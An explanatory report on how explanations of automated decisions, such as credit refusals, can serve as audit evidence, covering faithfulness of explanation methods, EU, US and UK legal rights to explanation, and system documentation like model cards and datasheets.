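# Explanations as audit evidence for AI-driven decisions: what can be required and how explanation methods mislead

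## What it means to explain an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely prepares, from data about that person. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and delivery platforms use them to suspend workers. These systems usually rely on a model, which is a formula or program that turns facts about a case into a number. Sometimes developers write the model by hand, but often a machine-learning procedure fits it to past cases.

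The provider builds or supplies the system, and the deployer uses it to make decisions. A bank that builds its own system is both. The affected person may want an explanation when a decision goes badly for them. So may an auditor, which here means anyone who checks the system on behalf of others, such as a bank's compliance staff, a regulator or a court-appointed expert. These parties often mean different things by "explanation".

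### From data to decision

An automated decision comes at the end of a series of steps. Someone collects data about a person, for example from an application form and a credit file. Software turns the data into features, the inputs the model uses, such as income or years in a job. The model combines the features into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a proposed outcome. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) describe a credit system that works this way in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. The model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, and the bank rejects anyone above a cut-off. The deployer may then apply business rules, which are fixed conditions outside the model, such as refusing loans to anyone in bankruptcy, whatever the score. A person may then look at the case and confirm or override the result. Tajouri and colleagues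 point out that most "decision tools" only produce a recommendation, and that the decision itself is the act that changes who gets what.

An invented lender will serve as the example throughout. It uses a scorecard, a simple model that gives points for each feature and adds them up; *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, lists credit risk among the fields that use them. The lender's formula is:

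score = 400 + 2 × income in thousands + 30 × years in the job

The lender approves applicants who score 600 or above. An applicant with an income of 40 and two years in her job scores 400 + 80 + 60 = 540, so the lender refuses her.

Now suppose that she has been four years in the job and a clerk typed 2. Her correct score is 600 and she should have had the loan. The model worked correctly, so an account of the model alone would miss the error. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such errors are common enough to matter in COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, many of which people enter by hand. Rudin notes that with a typing error in 1% of entries, more than half of all surveys would contain at least one (if the errors are independent,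 the figure is about 73%). An account of the model alone would also miss problems in how its output is used. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take it into account themselves, and Rudin thinks it possible that many are unaware of this.

### Models a person can read, and models nobody can

Anyone who has the lender's formula can recompute the score of 540 and see that each further year in the job adds 30 points for everybody, rich or poor, so two more years would have closed the gap. People call a model interpretable when, as here, its formula is enough to explain its decisions.

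Many deployed models are harder to follow. A decision tree is a sequence of if-then tests that ends in a number, and a small one is easy to follow, but a tree ensemble adds up the results of hundreds or thousands of trees. A neural network passes the features through layer after layer of multiplications, using weights that no developer chose by hand. Even in very basic networks, the raw weights mean nothing to a human reader, according to *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report on explainable AI (XAI) from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research body. The deployer can print out every number in the model and still not see the reason for a refusal.

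These models are hard to explain partly because of their size and partly because their features interact. In the scorecard, each feature contributes separately. Suppose instead that one tree adds 80 points when income is above 50 *and* time in the job is above three years, and otherwise adds nothing. When an applicant meets both conditions, the tree's rule doesn't determine how many of the 80 points come from income. Somebody has to choose a convention for splitting them, and in an ensemble the same problem arises in many of its trees. For models like these, researchers have developed post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the fact. The best known are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations.

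Rudin also counts any function that its owner keeps secret as a black box, however simple the function is. To an applicant who never sees it, the scorecard is as opaque as a neural network. Disclosure would remove the scorecard's opacity but would do very little about the network's.

### Four questions under one word

Someone who asks for an explanation of the refusal might be asking any of these:

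1. How does the system work in general?
2. What happened in this case?
3. Why did the model give this output?
4. Was the decision justified?

Only the first question is wholly about the system. Its answer is a system-level account, which would cover the formula, the threshold, the loans the lender uses the system for and how well it predicts. An answer to the second or third is a per-decision account, about one applicant on one day. CERRE calls these "global" and "local" explanations. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), draws a similar line between process-based explanations, about how an organisation governs its system, and outcome-based ones, about a particular decision.

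Sources also differ on what it means to explain "why" a decision was made. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, assigns "what happened" to transparency, "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability. Its "why" concerns the system's output and what that output means to the user. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, reports a distinction from English legal scholarship in which an explanation concerns *how* a decision came about and the reasons for it concern *why*. Tajouri and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations, which describe how someone reached a decision, from justifications, which give reasons meant to make it acceptable. So a lender that promises to tell applicants "why" could be promising to describe how the model calculated the result or to defend that result.

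An answer to one of the four questions usually doesn't answer the others. An auditor who knows the scorecard thoroughly and has read every test report on it still can't tell that a clerk typed 2 instead of 4. A full record of the case (inputs, model version, score and outcome) would show the 2. With a scorecard, the record also answers the third question, because anyone can add up the points: 80 from income, 60 from the job, and a total that is 60 short. This works only because the model is readable. If a neural network replaced the scorecard, an auditor could use the same record to reproduce the 540, but not to learn how the network produced it.

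The sum also doesn't show whether the lender was right. Whether thirty points for each year in the job is defensible depends on whether time in a job predicts repayment, how the rule affects people who left work to care for a child, and what the law allows. The formula contains none of this. A refusal can also be correct even if the stated reason for it is wrong. Brandes notes that the EU's Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. Even a perfect account of one refusal doesn't show how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid.

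### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because she rents her home. She may well believe this, since it sounds like something a lender would care about, but the scorecard has no input for housing. The explanation is plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing, but it is not faithful, because it misdescribes what the model did.

This version of the distinction comes from research on language software. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but false may be the worst case,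 because the judge will act on it.

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be unfaithful. Rudin's example is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. The news organisation fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can match the outputs of one that does not. Her objection concerns what COMPAS computes and leaves open whether the tool treats Black and white defendants fairly, which is a matter of justification.

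An auditor needs faithful explanations because the auditor is looking for things the model should not be doing. If a model marked people down for applying late at night, the true explanation of a refusal would sound absurd, but the auditor would need to see it. An explanation shaped to readers' expectations would give a sensible-sounding reason instead.

Readers' opinions can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, someone who could judge that would already understand the model and have no use for the explanation. Measuring whether people work better with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words in a text as its "reasons" when its answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the good answers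 and distrust the bad ones, even though every explanation they saw was false.

Perfect faithfulness is probably too much to ask, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose something. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a given model or kind of case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how to measure faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary from task to task. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. In this small sample, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty, and 23.5% had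 either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

### Who asks, and what for

The affected person usually wants to know whether it is worth objecting, and on what ground. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that a layperson needs only enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. The applicant has that evidence if her record says "2 years" for a job she has held for four, and she can see the error without a formula. Suspected discrimination is harder for her to support because the evidence is in other people's cases, and no explanation of her own case can provide it.

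Among the deployer's staff, a loan officer who must approve or override a score has little time and needs to know whether to rely on that particular score, while engineers want to find faults in the model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study, found that per-decision explanations went mostly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. Similarly, in the newer survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% of respondents named debugging as a goal and 8.8% named compliance with regulations. Tools developed for people who build models may be poorly suited to people who audit them.

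CERRE groups regulators, judges and auditors as one audience. All three have more time than the loan officer, but their needs differ. An internal auditor has to establish whether the system complies with the law and the organisation's own policies, ideally before anyone outside finds a violation. A regulator cares more about the pattern across thousands of decisions than about any one of them. A court typically has a single dispute before it, months or years old. It needs to know what the lender did at the time, so a better reason that the lender thought of afterwards is of little use.

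### Assertion and evidence

When a lender tells an applicant, "We refused you because you had been only two years in your job," the statement may be true, but it is only an assertion. It becomes evidence when someone who does not trust the lender can check it in a way that the lender could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on written descriptions of what goes on inside a language model, likewise requires that any test of an explanation be able to refute it. In the paper's example, a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after researchers scramble the model's weights.

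*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes what makes a claim checkable. The paper is about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending email, and its worked example is invented, but its method comes from ordinary assurance auditing and applies well enough here. Before anyone looks at a record, the claim must specify four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The lender's sentence specifies none of these. A checkable version might state that on 3 March the scorecard then in force, run on the inputs 40 and 2, gave 540 against a threshold of 600, and that no business rule or employee changed the outcome. An auditor can test that against the lender's logs and by rerunning the recorded version on the recorded inputs. Whether the 2 was correct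 is a separate claim, which the employer's payroll records would settle. If the logs for that day are gone, the right verdict in Zhao's scheme is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

It matters who writes the records, because checking their format cannot show whether they are true. Brandes took three made-up decision records and produced 164 variants, each with a single defect. An automatic format check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. A false record passes such a check if it is filled in properly, so the payroll file is more useful to the auditor than a second document from the lender.

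The same caution applies to the scorecard. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. The formula in the scorecard's documentation may differ from the one in the lender's software. An auditor can check by entering made-up applicants into the software and comparing each score with the one the documented formula gives.

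## What the law lets people and authorities demand

A lender's explanation for refusing credit becomes evidence once an outsider can check it, which outsiders can rarely do unless a law requires the lender to disclose information. The two most important general statutes in the European Union are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over the use of their personal data, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems. The United States has no federal equivalent of either, but lenders there have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s.

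### Which decisions the GDPR covers

The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which in the invented loan refusal is the lender. Article 22 protects people against decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must still let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) also lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them.

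Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer made up his own mind about the application, the applicant may have no claim under either article. A lender that bought its scores from a credit agency could also argue that its own staff made the decision, while the agency could say it had only supplied a number.

The leading case on that arrangement is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The dispute, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, was over whether a credit score is a "decision" under Article 22. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, or that refusing credit is serious enough for the article to apply. The Court held that a score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*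 quotes the Court's reasoning that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, and that treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in legal protection. That gap matters in practice because a bank that receives only a number can't explain how the agency arrived at it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so it applies even if the person hasn't objected.

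The Court did not quantify "strongly". An auditor could partly assess it by counting how often loan officers depart from the score. If they do so in one case in a hundred, they are probably not deciding much. If they do so in one case in five, the lender could reasonably argue that its staff decide, and the applicant might then lose her right to an explanation.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the biggest fine under Article 22 so far. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, Uber's systems deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. A driver without an account has no rides and no income. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. Uber had already incurred a €10 million fine in December 2023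 for not properly informing drivers.

Uber disputes the new decision, calling the fine disproportionate and saying that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also said that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The authority has published no total for the automated suspensions. Uber has since appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), so the findings may not stand. Records can show whether a human reviewed a given suspension, if Uber logged who opened the file and when.

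### What the explanation has to contain

The CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, settling a question lawyers had argued over for years. The case concerned a phone contract costing €10 a month.

A mobile operator refused a contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more than it had already sent her, which was a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency, because nobody could tell from this information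 how it had arrived at a prognosis about her.

After CK won, the agency sent her no further information, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. She sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court had to work out exactly what the agency must hand over, and it noticed that the information already supplied looked false. According to that information, CK had very good credit standing, but the agency had actually profiled her as unable to pay ten euros a month.

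The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address;
- the formula that produced the score;
- the value that the agency assigned to her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With all this, CK could have recomputed her own score and checked that the agency applied its rule consistently. The Vienna court thought that nothing less would let anyone verify the agency's account. It reasoned that the right of access would be worthless if controllers could give incorrect information undetected.

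The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It relied partly on the wording of the GDPR in different languages (the Czech text refers to a procedure and the Polish to principles) and partly on the purpose of the explanation. Article 22 lets people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, and it must let the person see which of her data the controller used, however complicated the controller's system is.

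The Court ruled that a controller does not satisfy Article 15 by sending a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The invented scorecard might be an exception, since its formula would fit in a letter that most applicants could follow.

The Court then suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. The refused applicant might be told, for example, that two more years in her job, or another 30,000 of income, would have brought her to 600. Such statements are counterfactual explanations, and they appeal to lenders because they would allow them to comply without revealing a formula.

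It fits awkwardly with the Court's own test, though. "Two more years would have been enough" is true of the scorecard, but it could also be true of a model that had deducted points for the applicant's postcode. She would then learn one way to pass, but not that her postcode had counted against her. The Court said only that the national court *could* find such information sufficient, and in the same judgment it required controllers to let people see which of their data had been used. A careful lender would therefore name all the inputs as well as the change that would have helped.

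The words "actually applied" matter most to an auditor because they make faithfulness, not just plausibility, a legal requirement. The Court applied this requirement to the suspicious score. If the agency's actual profiling differed from the "equal weighting" result it had sent to CK, the agency had to explain the procedure behind the actual profiling.

But the Court did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a general right to the material she would need to test the explanation. She can check the input data under the ordinary right of access in Article 15, and so find out if, for example, her record says "2 years" instead of "4". She has to take the rest largely on trust, unless an authority or a court examines it.

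### Trade secrets

The agency's main defence had been trade secrecy. An Austrian provision supported it by excluding access, as a rule, wherever access would compromise a business secret of the controller or of someone else. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion because the competing interests have to be weighed case by case. The GDPR's preamble protects trade secrets, but does not allow them to be used as grounds for withholding all information.

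The Court laid down a procedure instead:

1. The controller claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data.
2. It hands that information to the data protection authority or the court.
3. The authority or court weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see.

A controller that follows this procedure can still keep its formula from the applicant. But data protection authorities already have the power to obtain all the information they need for their tasks, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy.

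The weakness of step 3 is that it decides what to disclose, so an authority could carry it out properly without running the formula to check whether it gives the disputed score. Judges who suspect a false explanation, as the Vienna court did, would have good reason to appoint an expert to run it. The process is also slow. The Court of Justice answered more than five years after CK's first victory in court.

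The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but as of August 2026 they were still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until legislators agree on them, the two rulings still apply.

### Sector rules that drop the word "solely"

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a broader right. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data, so it applies even if a loan officer signs off on the decision. Consumers can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give the creditor their point of view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision.

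Article 18(8) requires the creditor to give the explanation, whereas the claimants in Dun & Bradstreet and SCHUFA had to deal with the agency that produced the score. A bank that buys scores will therefore need enough information from its supplier to explain them, and it would be wise to write that into the contract. Because Article 18(8) is part of a directive, consumers rely on the national laws that implement it, whose details can differ between countries.

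Platform workers have similar rights under the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026. It entitles them to an explanation of decisions that automated systems take or support, and to written reasons when a platform suspends or closes their account. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate an account. A driver suspended for a low rating could then demand reasons without first proving that no human took part.

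### The AI Act: explanations for people, files for authorities

The *EU AI Act* gives the person affected by a decision much less access to evidence than it gives the authorities. Her right, in Article 86, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one used to assess creditworthiness, hire people or end work relationships. Annex III also lists systems used in critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

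Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human took with the system's help, and the deployer has to say what the system contributed. A loan applicant could learn that the score was 540 and that the loan officer had no discretion below 600. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and other EU law often will for loans.

The Act also defines an AI system narrowly, as software that infers how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes rules that humans alone have defined. If the invented lender's staff picked the 2 and the 30 themselves, the lender could argue that its scorecard is not an AI system. The GDPR has no such limit and applies to a handwritten formula as well as a neural network.

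Deployers and authorities get their information under other articles. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare the technical documentation specified in Annex IV before putting a high-risk system on the market. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is short for a dispute like CK's. Article 13 entitles deployers to instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, its ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output. A deployer therefore depends on its provider for some of what it must tell the affected person.

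The applicant has no right to see any of these documents. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can demand the documentation and the training and test data. They can get the source code only if they need it and other means have proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request material under Article 77. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes them send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body that suspects a hiring system of discrimination can therefore get evidence about the whole system that is unavailable to rejected candidates.

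The strongest new powers belong to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. With some exceptions, they cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same corporate group, and systems inside very large online platforms. National authorities still supervise an ordinary bank with its own credit model. The European Parliament and Council allowed the Office to order companies to give it access to their systems and to explain them. Its officials can inspect premises, question staff, and bring in outside experts and auditors. A company that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, so it has a reason to check an explanation before sending it.

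### When the AI Act's provisions apply

The Omnibus postponed many of these duties. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 11 to 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The law's preamble attributes this to delays in technical standards and national authorities. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus does not amend Article 86. On its face, the AI Act has therefore given people a right to an explanation since August 2026.

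A deployer could still resist a request by arguing that no system is yet a "high-risk AI system", the term Article 86 uses. Article 6(2), which makes the Annex III systems high-risk, is in the part of the Act that legislators postponed to December 2027.

The other argument comes from Article 111(2). Under the amended text, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would let a lender that started using a credit model in 2026 and never redesigned it avoid Article 86 indefinitely. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

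However, the legislators changed the dates of specific sections and left Article 86 alone, and an affected person's right differs from the design requirements that the delay was meant to ease. Courts will have to settle the question. Meanwhile, people may not know that a high-risk system is being used on them, because the deployer's duty to tell them is also postponed. An applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027 does better to rely on the GDPR or, from November 2026, on the consumer credit rules.

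### The United States: specific reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a creditor that turns down an application to give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can request them, whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the statute, requires the principal reasons. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not enough. "Your score was 540 and we require 600" would therefore be an unlawful answer, even if it were true.

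Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and a creditor may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, just because it would puzzle the applicant. This is close to the Court of Justice's "actually applied" test, which also favours faithful reasons over plausible ones. But the creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

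It also leaves the creditor free to choose how to pick the principal reasons, and it describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The other compares them with the average among all applicants. These can disagree. The refused applicant earned 80 points for income and 60 for her job. Suppose the averages are as follows:

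| Comparison group | Income: average points | Her shortfall | Job: average points | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or just above the pass mark | 100 | 20 | 105 | 45 |
| All applicants | 130 | 50 | 90 | 30 |

With the first method, her main reason is time in the job, and with the second it is income. The model, the applicant and the score are the same, and the lender may use either method. An auditor who wants to test a stated reason therefore has to ask which method the lender used and whether it used the same one for every applicant.

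The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a creditor cannot excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by saying that its algorithm is too complex to understand. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model and that the creditor must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In 2023 it wrote that ticking a box on the sample form is not enough if none of the listed reasons is the real one. The CFPB reportedly withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders lost an official reading of the law, but the statute, the regulation and the requirement of accuracy remain. Regulation B also requires creditors to keep the application and the information they used to evaluate it, generally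 for 25 months in consumer cases, so an examiner can check the stated reasons against those records.

Outside credit, the states have made most of the rules. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making cover decisions that a business makes without human involvement on matters such as jobs, housing and lending. On request, a business must tell a consumer what it used the technology for, how the technology's logic produced an output about her, and how it used that output. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The underlying privacy statute exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial law, so the rules are likely to matter more to job applicants than to borrowers. Separate California employment rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

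Colorado passed a broader law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It was to require deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, say how much an AI system had contributed, and offer a chance to correct data and appeal. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect and returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 26-189, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to what Colorado deployers must do.

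### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive scheme. According to Mills & Reeve, the main change is that an organisation can now rely on its "legitimate interests" to automate a significant decision, a ground that the EU does not allow. The organisation must provide safeguards, such as information about the decision and a way to contest it before a human. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act also changes the test for whether a decision is automated, which now depends on whether there was *meaningful* human involvement, so a clerk who approves every score without looking at the file should not count.

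British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account, but it does not bind them. The regulator, the ICO, gives more detailed expectations in its guidance on explaining AI decisions, which distinguishes six kinds of explanation, including the rationale for a decision, the data behind it and who is responsible for it. The guidance is not law, and the ICO began reviewing it after the 2025 Act passed. An applicant in London can therefore expect to learn that a machine made the decision and to have a person reconsider it, but what she can demand to know about the model's reasoning is less settled than in Vienna.

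The table sets out the main rights. "Both" means that the holder can ask about the system as a whole and about single decisions.

| Right | Holder | Addressee | Level | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the procedure and principles applied (GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h)) | Affected person | Controller, including a credit agency whose score the lender draws strongly on | Single decision | Request after a solely automated decision with significant effects |
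| Human intervention and contest (GDPR, Art. 22(3)) | Affected person | Controller | Single decision | Such a decision, where the controller relies on contract or consent |
| All information needed for its tasks (GDPR, Art. 58) | Data protection authority | Controller and processor | Both | Investigation, complaint or trade-secret claim |
| Explanation and review of a credit assessment (Directive 2023/2225, Art. 18(8)) | Consumer | Creditor | Single decision | Assessment that involves automated processing; from 20 November 2026 |
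| Role of the system and main elements of the decision (AI Act, Art. 86) | Affected person | Deployer | Single decision | Adverse decision based on an Annex III system; formally from 2 August 2026, but open to dispute |
| Instructions for use (AI Act, Art. 13) | Deployer | Provider | System | Supply of a high-risk system; from 2 December 2027 for Annex III |
| Technical documentation and data (AI Act, Arts. 11 and 74, Annex IV) | Market surveillance authority | Provider | System | Supervision; documentation duty from 2 December 2027 for Annex III |
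| Documentation under the Act (AI Act, Art. 77) | Body protecting fundamental rights | Market surveillance authority | Both | Need for the material to fulfil its mandate |
| Specific principal reasons (ECOA and Regulation B) | Credit applicant | Creditor | Single decision | Refusal or other adverse action, automated or not |
| Logic and use of the output (California privacy rules) | Consumer | Business | Single decision | Request after a significant decision without human involvement; existing users comply by 1 January 2027 |
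| Information, human review and contest (UK GDPR after the 2025 Act) | Affected person | Controller | Single decision | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement |

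## System documentation and the record of a single decision

The legal rights to information lead to two kinds of record. System documentation describes the whole system, and developers write most of it before anyone uses the system. A decision record covers one case, and software creates it while handling that case. Resolving the refused applicant's dispute may require both.

### What the documents contain

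The AI Act requires a technical file from providers of high-risk systems. Developers also use datasheets and model cards. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) sets out seven groups of questions for the creators of a dataset to answer. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a card of one or two pages, with nine sections, for each trained model. A validation report records the tests run to decide whether the model was good enough to use. The documents overlap, and a technical file can include the other three.

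| Document | Item | Audit question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Purpose, provider and version | Is the lender using the system for what its developers built it for? |
| | Design choices and the reasons for them | Who decided to use a particular feature, and why? |
| | Connected software and human oversight | What, apart from the model, can change an outcome? |
| | Risks, tests and monitoring plan | What did the provider expect to go wrong, and would it notice? |
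| | Changes over the system's life | Which version was in force on a given day? |
| Datasheet | Motivation and composition | Whom do the data describe, and who is missing? |
| | Collection | Where did the data come from, and did the people in them know? |
| | Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | How did developers fill gaps, and what did they count as "repaid"? |
| | Uses, distribution and maintenance | Do the data suit this use, and who corrects errors? |
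| Model card | Model details | Who made this version, and how does it differ from the last? |
| | Intended use | Did the developers advise against what the lender is doing? |
| | Factors | For which groups or conditions might performance differ? |
| | Metrics, including decision thresholds | What counted as good performance, and at what cut-off? |
| | Evaluation data; training data | Did the developers test on people like the lender's applicants? |
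| | Quantitative analyses | How often is the model wrong about each group? |
| | Ethical considerations; caveats and recommendations | Which problems did the developers already know about? |
| Validation report | Test method and results | Does the model beat a simpler alternative on cases it has not seen? |
| | Weaknesses and sign-off | Who accepted the model's faults, and on what conditions? |

In lending, the datasheet's entry on composition matters because a lender observes repayment only on loans it made, so its training data usually contain nothing about how refused applicants would have behaved. Preprocessing can matter as much. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) recommends recording which proxies developers chose and why, since a proxy can be a poor measure of what they care about. Its example is using school grades as a proxy for a student's success.

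Model cards should give results for combinations of groups as well as for each group separately. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate why with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, so it couldn't have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired as secretaries were all white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were all men.

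A validation report should also name the measure behind any claim of fairness. Cobbe, Lee and Singh describe the dispute over whether COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was racially biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more than twice as likely as white people to have been rated medium or high risk. The developers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both figures can be correct, and no model could have met both standards at once in that population. An auditor can therefore conclude little from a statement that a model passed its fairness test without knowing which test was used.

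Even a small table of results needs checking. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues built a demonstration credit model and tested it on 200 loans, of which it classified 148 (74%) correctly. According to their table, only 35 of the loans were bad risks, so approving every loan would have been right more often (82.5%). However, about 30% of the loans in the public German dataset they used are bad risks, which is close to the 59 out of 200 that the table lists as the model's *predictions*. The table's rows and columns have therefore probably been swapped. If so, the model slightly beats approving every loan (74% against 70.5%), but 38 of its 52 errors are bad loans that it approved. The accuracy is the same either way, but an auditor with the individual test predictions could check for the swap in minutes.

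### How complete the documents are

Developers often leave out of their documentation what an auditor most needs. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It found a section on training in 74.3% of cards, but one on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 47% had an evaluation section. The data are from October 2022, and most of these models were probably never used to make decisions about people, so the figures are better evidence of developers' habits than of banks' practices. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found a similar pattern for public datasets, whose creators described possible uses best, and collection and processing worst.

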